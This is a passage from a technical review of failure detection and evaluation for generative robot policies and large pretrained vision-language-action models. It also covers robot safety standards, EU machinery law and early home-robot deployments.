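To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks and estimates their entropy, which is high when the samples are scattered and low when they form tight groups. Suppose every sample moves the gripper exactly 10 centimetres, half of them left and half right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but with 1-centimetre bins the entropy is only 1 bit, because there are two equally likely outcomes. If the samples are spread evenly over eight adjacent bins, the standard deviation falls to about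 2.3 centimetres, but the entropy rises to 3 bits. FIPER therefore rates a policy with two clear options as more certain than one with many slightly different actions.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent predictions, so one strange image is less likely to trigger an alarm and a long run doesn't automatically build up a high total.

The tests covered five tasks. In simulation, a robot sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks, or performed the Push-T task. On real hardware, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair. The Push-T and chair data came from Agia and colleagues. The altered versions of the other three tasks used blocks of different sizes, targets in different places, and ropes that started twisted or in a different shape.

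FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78 percent, ranging from 66 percent on the sorting task to 96 percent on the chair task. In Römer and colleagues' versions of the earlier methods, Xu and colleagues' flow-based score averaged 69 percent and the consistency score averaged 68 percent. On Push-T, the consistency score reached only 71 percent, whereas Agia and colleagues had reported more than 90 percent. Römer and colleagues averaged over ten threshold levels and chose settings that rewarded early alarms. A monitor's measured accuracy therefore depends a great deal on how researchers test it, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

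The next table shows how FIPER's results varied with the rule for combining the two signs and the type of threshold. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a percentage of the time limit.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs are high | Separate for each time step | 91 | 65 | 30 |
| Both signs are high | Conformal band | 72 | 84 | 47 |
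| Either sign is high | Separate for each time step | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Either sign is high | Conformal band | 98 | 18 | 8 |

With separate thresholds for each time step, requiring both signs instead of either one cut false alarms from 95 to 35 percent of successful runs, while the share of failures caught fell only from 100 to 91 percent. This supports the idea that most of these failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either sign when a failure could hurt someone, but a monitor that interrupts nearly every successful run would be hard to use.

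Even a false-alarm rate of 35 percent can make most alarms false when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 runs. The monitor would catch about 9 of those failures but also stop about 32 of the 90 successful runs, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate might be lower in familiar surroundings, since the tests included successful runs in altered scenes.

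### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

All three monitoring studies use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set the alarm threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Yuan and colleagues used the same method to decide when a robot should ask for help.

The argument depends only on ranking. Suppose someone records 19 successful runs, and the robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions. Each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that it is the new one is 1 in 20. If the threshold equals the highest of the 19 recorded scores, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent. It doesn't matter what the score measures or how its values are distributed. In general, with *M* recorded runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the recorded score with rank

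$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. For 50 runs and a rate of 5 percent, that is the 49th. For the 10 runs in the chair task, it would be the 11th, which doesn't exist. The highest of 10 scores guarantees a rate of only 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, so the chair monitor had no valid 5 percent guarantee.

This argument covers one score per run, but a monitor checks the score repeatedly. Agia and colleagues solve this with their running total, which never falls. A run that crosses the threshold at any point therefore also ends above it, so ranking the final totals is enough.

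A separate threshold for each time step does not have this property. If 5 percent of successful runs cross the threshold at each of 20 steps, and the steps are independent, 64 percent of successful runs will cross it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real scores change gradually, so the actual figure would be lower. Römer and colleagues used these thresholds for their main results and state that their guarantee doesn't cover such thresholds. The conformal band in the table, which accounts for the whole run, produced fewer false alarms but missed more failures.

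Like Yuan and colleagues' guarantee, this one covers only runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones. If a green towel replaces the grey one, the new run's score may be higher simply because of the colour, so the run is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. Xu and colleagues' robot tests show how far the false-alarm rate can then rise. The consistency score did well in experiments with altered boxes, but the guarantee does not cover such changes.

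Conformal calibration on successful runs guarantees only a limit on false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the guarantee while missing every failure. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on catching failures would require recorded failures as well as successes. Even then, it would apply only to failures like the recorded ones.

Combining monitors also changes the guarantee on false alarms. Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its parts does, so two monitors with false-alarm rates of 5 percent could together reach 10 percent. Sentinel's video model has no guaranteed rate. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signs are present, so it can't produce more false alarms than either sign would alone.

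### Backing up and trying again

A monitor that only stops the robot leaves the task unfinished. *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes REACH, a system that moves the robot back after an alarm and lets the policy try again. Its error detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct observations, trained on the same data as the policy. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar observations badly, and recovery starts when the reconstruction error exceeds a conformal threshold. After the robot moves back, the policy samples new actions, and guidance steers it away from those likely to fail.

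On a real robot, the ordinary diffusion policy opened a drawer in 23 percent of runs and folded clothes in 28 percent. Steering without the error detector raised these rates to 26 and 31 percent. With the detector and the retreat, they rose to 35 and 38 percent. Most of the improvement came with the detector, but more than 60 percent of runs still failed.

REACH makes about three times as many attempts as the original policy at the critical points of a task. If each attempt were an independent whole run with a 23 percent chance of success, three attempts would open the drawer 54 percent of the time (1 − 0.77³), but the actual rate was much lower. The comparison is rough because the robot repeats only parts of a run, but it suggests that many retries fail for the same reason as the original attempt or that the detector misses many failures.

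Retrying works only if the scene can return to its earlier state. A robot can let go of a drawer handle and reach for it again, but it can't put spilled water back in the cup. The system's designers acknowledge this limitation and argue that the system can often reject bad actions before the robot executes them. That requires an alarm before contact, and the slower monitors don't raise one in time.

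An alarm can also indicate, after the run has ended, that the training data need attention. Agia's thesis describes CUPID, which uses influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered a policy's success rate. It scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure, traces those scores back to the demonstrations, and helps researchers decide which to keep. In tests on data of mixed quality, policies trained on the selected demonstrations performed significantly better, even when these were only a fraction of the original set.

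### A blade-first handover in a familiar room

None of these studies measured whether a monitor would catch a misaligned behaviour mode, so this has to be inferred from how the monitors work. For example, a policy trained on both handle-first and blade-first knife handovers might present the blade to someone in the same room where the operators recorded the demonstrations.

The consistency score would probably stay low, because each plan continues the previous one once the policy has committed to the blade-first handover. The score might rise briefly as the policy settles on a handover, but it would rise just as much if that handover were handle-first.

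A monitor for unfamiliar scenes would have little to detect either, because the room, the knife and the person are all familiar, and half the demonstrations showed the blade pointing at the person. The actions would also be fairly certain. Before the policy commits, its samples may form two tight groups, which FIPER is designed to treat as low uncertainty. With both unfamiliarity and uncertainty low, FIPER would raise no alarm.

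The video model has the best chance of catching this, because it receives a written description of the task. Agia and colleagues instruct it to look for a robot acting "incorrectly or unsafely", and their description of box closing says not to grip the lids. A similar description could say that the handle must face the person. But the model would have to detect which end of the knife is in front, and it missed 23 percent of failures in the box test with mostly erratic runs, where the errors were visually subtle. It might also answer after the person had reached for the knife. Wu and colleagues' method avoids that delay by predicting outcomes before the robot acts, but the robot has to pause before each plan.

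Researchers score monitors in a way that doesn't reward solving this problem. Agia and colleagues define failure as not completing the task, so they would count a blade-first handover as a success and an alarm about it as a false alarm. A monitor tuned for high accuracy on such labels would learn not to flag the handover.

Changing the calibration data might help. Agia and colleagues manually removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour from the calibration data, because a monitor calibrated on runs that damage the box would treat damage as normal. Someone could similarly train and calibrate an unfamiliarity monitor only on handle-first handovers, so that a blade pointing at the person would count as unfamiliar. Someone would still have to label the handovers, and the monitor would have to respond to the direction of the blade. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes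 relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. Such a score might not distinguish the two handovers, because the gripper is closed around the knife in both.

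## Whether larger pretrained policies still fail in these ways

Most of the policies described so far learned a single task from a few hundred demonstrations at most, so their failures might come from too little data. *π0* (2024), which introduced a large robot policy of the same name, suggests that data from many tasks and robots include scenes, corrections and recoveries that a narrow dataset may lack, and that training on such data may make policies more robust.

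π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), the same kind of policy as the π0.5 model that Liu and colleagues steered. Users can run such a policy directly on a new task or fine-tune it with their own demonstrations. Controlled tests confirm that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs and helps it cope with changed scenes. But pretrained policies still freeze, miss grasps and pick up the wrong object.

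### Fewer demonstrations for the same result

The most carefully controlled comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's test of its own models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and fine-tuned it separately for each test task. They compared the fine-tuned policies with the same network trained from scratch on each task alone.

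The tests included 1,800 runs on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. Each policy ran 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 times in simulation. The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing. They arranged the objects to match a reference picture overlaid on the camera image, so every policy started from nearly the same scene.

Pretraining greatly reduced the task data needed. In one real-world task, setting a breakfast table, the fine-tuned policy got further with 15 percent of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them. The policy trained from scratch never finished the task. On five long simulated tasks, the fine-tuned policies needed less than 30 percent of the data to match those trained from scratch.

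The fine-tuned policies had the largest advantage in changed scenes. On 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, they clearly beat the from-scratch policies on three and lost on one. When the researchers changed the lighting, camera settings, textures and colours, the fine-tuned policies won on ten and again lost on one. Pretraining therefore made the policies more tolerant of distribution shift, but success rates still fell on most tasks.

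Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did about as well as the from-scratch policies in simulation and worse on real robots in familiar conditions. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that its small language network made it respond poorly to instructions. They later found that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data, which may have hurt the policy's performance.

The success rates themselves are a poor guide to how reliable such robots are, because the researchers aimed for tasks with success rates of around 50 percent to make the comparisons informative. The comparisons also needed many runs. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the measured difference between them has a standard error of

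$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

for *n* runs each. That is 22 percentage points for 10 runs, 10 points for 50 and 5 points for 200. With 10 runs each, even a gap of 40 points could be chance. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Their own analysis leaves out another source of variation, the randomness of training, which in the Push-T mode collapse experiment decided which way round a policy pushed the block.

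### Robots that stop or never start

More data evidently did not prevent one fine-tuned policy from freezing. The policy was pretrained and then fine-tuned on 490 demonstrations of turning a cup upside down in simulation, but in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. It succeeded in 33.5 percent of runs, well below both the from-scratch policy and the pretrained policy without fine-tuning. It did not freeze this way in the scenes with changed lighting and textures.

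The teleoperation recordings are one possible cause. Some began with the robot standing still, because the operator made a mistake or the control software was slow to load. Policies trained on these recordings had trouble starting to move. The researchers tried removing everything recorded before the gripper had moved 5 centimetres or turned 15 degrees.

This filter helped the from-scratch policies in simulation. But when the researchers applied it to the pretraining data, the pretrained policy more often began a task nobody had asked for. They decided to pretrain on the unfiltered recordings and use filtered ones for later training in simulation. The cup policy may have retained a tendency to stand still from pretraining, but that does not explain why the pretrained policy did much better before fine-tuning.

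Pauses later in a task can cause the same problem. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes more than 300 informal trials of one π0 model. When told to open a drawer, the robot sometimes gripped the handle and then stopped. The researchers suggest that in most training images of a gripper on a handle, the robot was standing still. The model has no memory and always outputs the most common action for the current image, so the robot stays still.

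Suppose the robot was standing still in 60 percent of those training moments and pulling in the other 40 percent. A policy that always picks the more likely action never opens the drawer, because standing still leaves the image unchanged and the policy picks the same action again. If it samples actions in proportion to their frequency in training, the chance that it is still waiting after five predictions is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Engineers at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, recommended this kind of sampling to the Pennsylvania team. It would get the robot moving, but could also make it move when it should wait.

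### Seven policies at seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test of whether pretrained policies work in places their developers never prepared. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes. Each evaluator ran two policies from the same starting arrangement without knowing which was which, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred and explained why. They then ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, so the 612 comparisons produced 4,284 runs, seven per comparison.

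All seven policies controlled the same type of robot, a Franka arm with one camera on its wrist and at least one more beside the arm. They were built on π0 or on PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and trained further on DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations. Several of the researchers had also worked on π0, but the comparisons were blind, which limits how much this could have biased the results.

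The policies coped well with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were more reliable at picking up, placing and pushing objects than at folding cloth, using tools or aligning parts precisely. Tasks that had several steps or depended on an object's colour or type were also difficult. With cloth and tools, the robots often made only part of the movement or froze.

Policies that used flow matching did worse than some others when given precise instructions, such as to knock over one named object. The strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, is also generative, but it represents actions as a series of symbols and predicts them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

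A language model summarised the evaluators' comments on each policy. Its report on π0-FAST-DROID lists freezing after a first mistake, grasping an object similar to the requested one, and holding an object over the target without letting go. It also describes the robot backing off and trying again after a missed grasp, which supports the argument that broad data can teach recovery. Atreya and colleagues checked the report's comparisons with other policies against the win rates, and most matched. The list of failures is less certain and doesn't include frequencies.

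The same model showed many of the same failures in the Pennsylvania kitchen trials. GRASP Lab puts the model's success rate at roughly 20 to 50 percent on simple tasks without fine-tuning. This is an impression rather than a measured average, because the team improvised tasks and looked for difficult cases. They were still impressed that a downloaded policy could do anything useful on their robot, and that it could handle transparent bottles and people moving in the background.

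These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones score higher. On the leaderboard for NVIDIA's RoboLab, a benchmark whose rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, 17 policies rank above π0-FAST. π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 trials (23 percent) in its best of three test categories and 14 of 220 (6 percent) in its worst. The university results show that large-scale pretraining did not remove these failures from that generation of models, but they probably overstate how often the best current policies fail.

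### Reworded instructions and covered cameras

π0.5 had a low success rate on LIBERO-PRO with moved objects and changed instructions, and GRASP Lab found similar sensitivity to wording. When told to "close the toilet", the robot wandered aimlessly and never closed the toy toilet, but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". The scene and the required movement were the same, so the robot had the skill but didn't connect it to the first instruction. Steering or a better instruction could fix this failure without new demonstrations.

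The policy also did not reliably stop when the instruction made no sense. When the team typed random letters, the robot picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in the DROID dataset. He et al.'s diffusion policy similarly carried out a familiar action that its input did not justify, by replaying a demonstration in an unfamiliar scene.

To test how much the policy relied on each camera, the team ran four trials per condition in which they told the robot to put a pink object in a bowl. The robot succeeded in all four trials with both cameras uncovered, and in two when someone covered the side camera partway through. With the wrist camera covered, it froze in all four. Four trials give only a rough success rate, but the contrast suggests that the policy relied heavily on the wrist camera. A policy can therefore seem robust to visual changes just because those changes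 affect a camera it hardly uses.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing evaluations of VLAs as insufficient, partly because the benchmarks that include language often cover few tasks. A single success rate also doesn't distinguish a robot that attempts the wrong thing from one that attempts the right thing and fails, and these two problems need different remedies.

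### What the developers report

Physical Intelligence measured these two problems separately for π0.5, the successor to π0. The company trained versions of the model without certain types of data and recorded how often each followed the instruction and how often it succeeded. The table gives both rates as percentages for familiar and unfamiliar test conditions.

| Training data | Familiar: followed / succeeded | Unfamiliar: followed / succeeded |
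|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 86 / 83 | 94 / 94 |
| Without web data | 86 / 82 | 80 / 74 |
| Without data from other types of robot | 74 / 67 | 67 / 49 |
| Without robot data from many environments | 66 / 57 | 33 / 31 |

If every success required following the instruction, the full model succeeded almost every time it followed one, and most of its remaining failures were failures to follow the instruction. Removing the data from many environments mainly caused this kind of failure in unfamiliar conditions. Removing the data from other robots also made execution worse, and the robot succeeded in only 49 / 67 ≈ 73 percent of the cases where it followed the instruction.

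This is strong evidence that varied data reduce complete task failures, because the versions differed in their training data. It is weaker evidence of how π0.5 would perform elsewhere, because the company chose the tasks and ran the tests. The full model also did better in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones, which suggests that the two sets of tests differed in difficulty or that chance affected the results.

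In a later test, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 to attempt the "Robot Olympics", a list of challenges published by Benjie Holson that includes washing a greasy pan, turning socks inside out and putting a key in a lock. Using an outsider's list makes it harder for a developer to select tasks that suit its robot, although the company still did the testing itself.

A robot with a high success rate may still be unable to work unattended for long. Agia's thesis distinguishes the capability to do a task from the reliability that deployment requires. If attempts are independent and each has a 94 percent chance of success, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.94²⁰, or about 29 percent. For an even chance of 100 successes in a row, each attempt must succeed about 99.3 percent of the time. Showing that a policy is this reliable takes far more runs than most robot studies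 include. Even 100 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent.

### What the success rates leave out

None of these evaluations reports a deployment success rate, so they can't show whether pretraining reduces misaligned behaviour modes. RoboArena comes closest because its evaluators also said which run they preferred. In 11 percent of comparisons, their preference did not match the progress scores, for example when they preferred one policy despite scoring both equally.

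Some of their comments describe how the robot did the task. In one comparison, both policies moved a computer mouse to the correct place, but one appeared to drop it too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both robots picked up a cup that they should have pushed. The evaluator preferred the one that then returned to its starting position, because the other kept grabbing the cup.

An evaluator can prefer one of two runs even when neither is acceptable. If both policies hand over a knife blade-first, for example, the evaluator may still prefer the smoother handover. Counting acceptable runs therefore requires a separate question about each run, such as whether the handle faced the person.

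The Toyota researchers already had a procedure that could include such questions. Their evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each real run, covering progress ("robot grasped the apple") and mistakes ("robot dropped apple"). Other people rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the original answers on 2.3 percent of the success judgements and 6.3 percent of the questions overall. Evaluators might disagree more about whether a grip is safe than about whether an apple fell, but they could clearly record much more than task completion.

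Available examples show that pretrained policies can have misaligned modes too. When GRASP Lab asked π0 to touch the index finger of an outstretched hand, the robot touched the correct finger but pressed too hard, so it completed the task in an unacceptable way. Wang and colleagues' edited π0.5 policy still sometimes presented the blade.

It is less clear whether large policies also lose behaviour modes during training. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on all 130 tasks of LIBERO and found that a regression loss worked about as well as flow matching. High success on these tasks therefore doesn't require a policy that can represent several actions for the same observation. But the researchers looked for separate clusters of actions only in smaller policies trained on single tasks. Finding out whether π0 keeps several modes would require repeating that test on it.

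### Learning from the robot's own runs

Developers have also begun to train large policies on recordings of robots running by themselves, including failed runs. This could help with complete task failures because the recordings contain situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. People can add corrections, as Zeng and colleagues did in the table-leg task, or reinforcement learning can make actions that led to success more likely.

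Whether this also reduces misaligned behaviour depends on what counts as success. Suppose a policy starts with equal numbers of handle-first and blade-first knife handovers. Handle-first handovers succeed 75 percent of the time and blade-first ones 95 percent, roughly the completion rates of Wang and colleagues' two edited policies. Someone keeps only the completed runs, retrains the policy to match them, and repeats the process. After *k* rounds, the blade-first share is

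$$\frac{0.95^k}{0.95^k + 0.75^k}$$

The share of runs showing the unwanted behaviour rises from 50 percent to 56 percent after one round of training and 77 percent after five. The task completion rate also rises, from 85 to about 90 percent, so the policy appears to improve while it becomes more dangerous. This model is simplified, but real training also favours the unwanted behaviour whenever that behaviour is easier to complete and the reward measures only completion.

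Labelling blade-first handovers as failures reverses the trend, even with imperfect labels. If a reviewer misses one blade-first handover in ten, 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent of blade-first attempts stay in the training data, compared with 75 percent of handle-first ones. The blade-first share then falls to about 11 percent after one round and 2 percent after two.

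## What these failures mean for robots working near people

Laboratories usually test a policy over a few dozen runs, whereas a robot in a home or workplace repeats its tasks every day. A robot that attempted 200 tasks a day and succeeded at 95 percent of them, the rate Chi and colleagues measured on the real Push-T task, would fail ten times a day on average.

Chi and colleagues' figure came from 20 trials, and even a perfect score in 20 trials would leave room for a high failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

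$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Twenty trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a robot's failure rate is below about 14 percent. At 200 tasks a day, that could still mean about 28 daily failures. Showing with the same confidence that the robot fails at most once a week, or once in 1,400 tasks, would take about 4,200 runs without a failure.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble everyday use and that failures occur independently. If a policy can't grasp one cup, the household that owns it will see the same failure each time the robot tries to pick it up. Agia argues that reliable physical interaction determines whether a robot can work by itself outside carefully engineered surroundings.

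### A missed grasp, a broken cup and a cut hand

Ten failures a day could be a nuisance or a serious danger. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of an injury or damage to health. By that definition, ten missed grasps a day may be a smaller risk than one dropped knife a month. If one failure in a thousand injured somebody, ten failures a day would cause between three and four injuries a year.

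The table compares four outcomes with what a test of task completion would record.

| Outcome | Example | Can the robot undo it? | Result in a completion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The gripper closes beside the cup | Yes | Success, if a later attempt works |
| Broken object | The cup falls and shatters | No | Failure |
| Contaminated food or drink | A gripper finger dips into the water | No, someone has to replace the water | Success |
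| Injury | The robot presents a knife blade-first and cuts a hand | No | Success, if the person takes the knife |

The task completion rate is a poor measure of danger. A policy that contaminates a drink once a week may do more harm than one that breaks a cup once a week, yet it has a higher completion rate because it still serves the drink.

### When the task looks done

When a robot knocks over a cup, anyone in the room can see the failure, clean up and stop the robot. If the robot instead dips a finger in the water before serving it, the cup still arrives upright and full, so the guest may drink the water and nobody has a reason to report a problem. The robot's records will contain another success, which a developer may then use as training data.

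Whether a behaviour is acceptable also depends on the user and the situation. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, gripping the rim was wrong for serving water but right when oil covered the handle. A rim grip would also be harmless on a dirty cup going to the dishwasher. A permanent ban on rim grips would prevent the first problem but would also stop the robot from using the right grip when the handle is oily. The camera image may not show whether a rim grip is acceptable, because a cup of water for a guest can look the same as one that someone is about to pour away.

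Someone has to notice a misaligned mode before it can be corrected, but it can then be easier to correct than a complete task failure. Developers can target that one behaviour in training, as Wang and colleagues did with the blade-first handover, whereas failures such as dropping or tilting an object take many more forms.

### Standards for factories and homes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the new edition clarifies the requirements for functional safety, which means that protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed. The new edition also divides robots into two classes, describes how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

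The revision also incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots working together, according to The Robot Report. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, says the standard now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". This suits learned policies, because the same arm can be fairly harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife.

ISO 10218 does not cover the robot serving water at home. The first part of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), applies only to industrial environments and excludes service robots and household products. ISO 13482 covers robots that help people in private or commercial settings. Its current edition dates from 2014, and in mid-2026 the final draft of a replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval.

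The new edition covers physical contact between people and robots, but it may not specify how much contact is safe. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the proposed update includes no limits, test methods or means of enforcement.

Work on humanoids is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It applies only to robots that must actively balance, in workplaces that restrict public access. Novanta is in the working group, and its *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of the project to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028. Cutting a robot's power is one of the oldest safety measures, but a two-legged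 robot may fall on someone when its power is cut.

China is developing its own standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator recently approved six for humanoid robots, including one on how they perceive their surroundings. A government draft described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) would add many more by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology.

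### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must identify hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate the risks. They must then remove hazards by design where possible, add protective measures against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings to users, such as a line in the manual telling people to check their water for gripper marks.

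The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires manufacturers to get an outside assessment for six categories of machinery. Two of them cover machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A policy that folds laundry may fall outside those two if a conventional controller enforces the safety limits, but a learned monitor that decides whether an arm may keep moving near a person is more likely to be covered. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions.

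Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The policies described so far have fixed weights once training ends, so a manufacturer could argue that they don't evolve. But Intertek interprets the term more broadly than many technologists would expect.

In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products now start on the same date. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, and explains that manufacturers may use AI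 Act standards to show conformity in the meantime.

Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, estimates that avoiding a second assessment will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that lawmakers narrowed the strict, binding rules written specifically for AI to exclude AI that protects workers.

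The objection will be hard to judge until the Commission writes the new requirements. The AI Act's high-risk rules address unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness, which are central to the failures of generative policies. If the Commission carries those rules over in full, workers will lose little protection. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) concluded that the change creates no immediate new obligations for all machinery.

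### Requirements that a sampled action may break

If a policy counts as self-evolving, its control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce the movement space by checking each commanded position before it reaches the motors. Enforcing the task is harder. In GRASP Lab's trials, a pretrained policy given random letters as its instruction picked up marker pens, and all of those movements could have been within the permitted space.

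Other requirements apply to all machinery. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine holds may fall or be ejected. A conventional program usually repeats the same motion under the same conditions, so a passed test is good evidence that the next run will succeed. A generative policy may grip an object by the handle in the test and by the rim an hour later. Engineers can make its output repeatable by fixing the starting noise, as Pan and colleagues did in one experiment, but a slightly different camera image would still produce an untested action.

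Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell its operators what it will do and why. A diffusion policy's plan lists positions but not the reasons for them. Wu and colleagues' system generated sentences from such plans, but they were sometimes wrong.

Manufacturers must prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes made while the machine learns. The Push-T mode collapse experiment suggests that a company retraining its policy on new recordings can unintentionally change other behaviour, so each new version would need its own safety tests.

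These rules do not ban robots that occasionally fail at a task, such as by dropping a cup. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. The rules do not apply until January 2027, so it is not yet clear how strictly authorities will interpret that exception for learned policies.

### Limits that work without knowing the task

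Limits on speed, force and workspace avoid many of these difficulties because enforcing them doesn't require knowing which behaviour the policy is carrying out. A separate controller can slow or refuse any command that exceeds them. An arm's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms has 2 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed.

A slower arm also stops sooner. If it takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b*, it travels

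$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the distance is 35 centimetres at 1 metre per second and about 4 centimetres at 0.25. This holds whether the policy is replaying the wrong demonstration, drifting off course or switching between plans.

The held object can reduce this protection considerably. A force of 50 newtons spread over 5 square centimetres of padded gripper is a firm push. The same force on 1 square millimetre of a blade produces 500 times the pressure. A force limit chosen for an empty gripper may therefore be far too high for one holding a knife.

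Such limits also don't prevent misaligned modes that are slow and gentle. A robot can put its finger in a guest's water at low speed, with almost no force and well inside its workspace. The limits can also cause complete task failures. If the controller keeps shortening the policy's movements, the arm may end up in positions that the demonstrations don't include, and a tight force limit can prevent the robot from opening a jar.

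Physical safeguards also depend on assumptions about how people behave. *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's summary of a US workplace safety record, describes a February 2019 accident in which a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm then ruptured the worker's intestines. An interlock normally stops a machine from running while its door is open, so it offers little protection to someone who shuts the door from inside. The account does not mention a learned policy and is not evidence about generative ones, but it shows how badly a robot arm can injure someone when a safeguard does not cover the person's location.

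### How companies are fielding robots in 2026

Few humanoid robots work near people yet. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. Carmakers were running pilots with single- or double-digit numbers of robots per plant. But in June 2026 China launched an initiative that aims for regular deployment in representative settings by the end of the year, Xinhua reports.

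The best-documented home robot is NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid from the company 1X that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Its safety depends partly on synthetic tendons that limit the force it can exert by accident (SlashGear, *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*). Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with touch sensors and force control, but considers reliable autonomy the missing part.

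1X also restricts what the robot does. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news article, the robot will do only basic chores on its own for its first owners, and cooking will be blocked at the start. Owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter. Blocking cooking probably does little to make the robot more reliable at other chores, but it makes failures less severe by keeping the robot away from hot pans and many uses of knives.

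For unfamiliar chores, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers NEO from the United States. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. These sessions also provide training data. The employee connects only when the owner has scheduled and approved a session, so the sessions do not provide constant supervision when NEO works alone.

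Robots can still fail when a person controls them. SlashGear reports that NEO did nothing autonomously when the Wall Street Journal tested it in 2025. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person steered NEO throughout, yet the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. If policies learn from such sessions, their training data could include the operators' awkward or unsafe habits.

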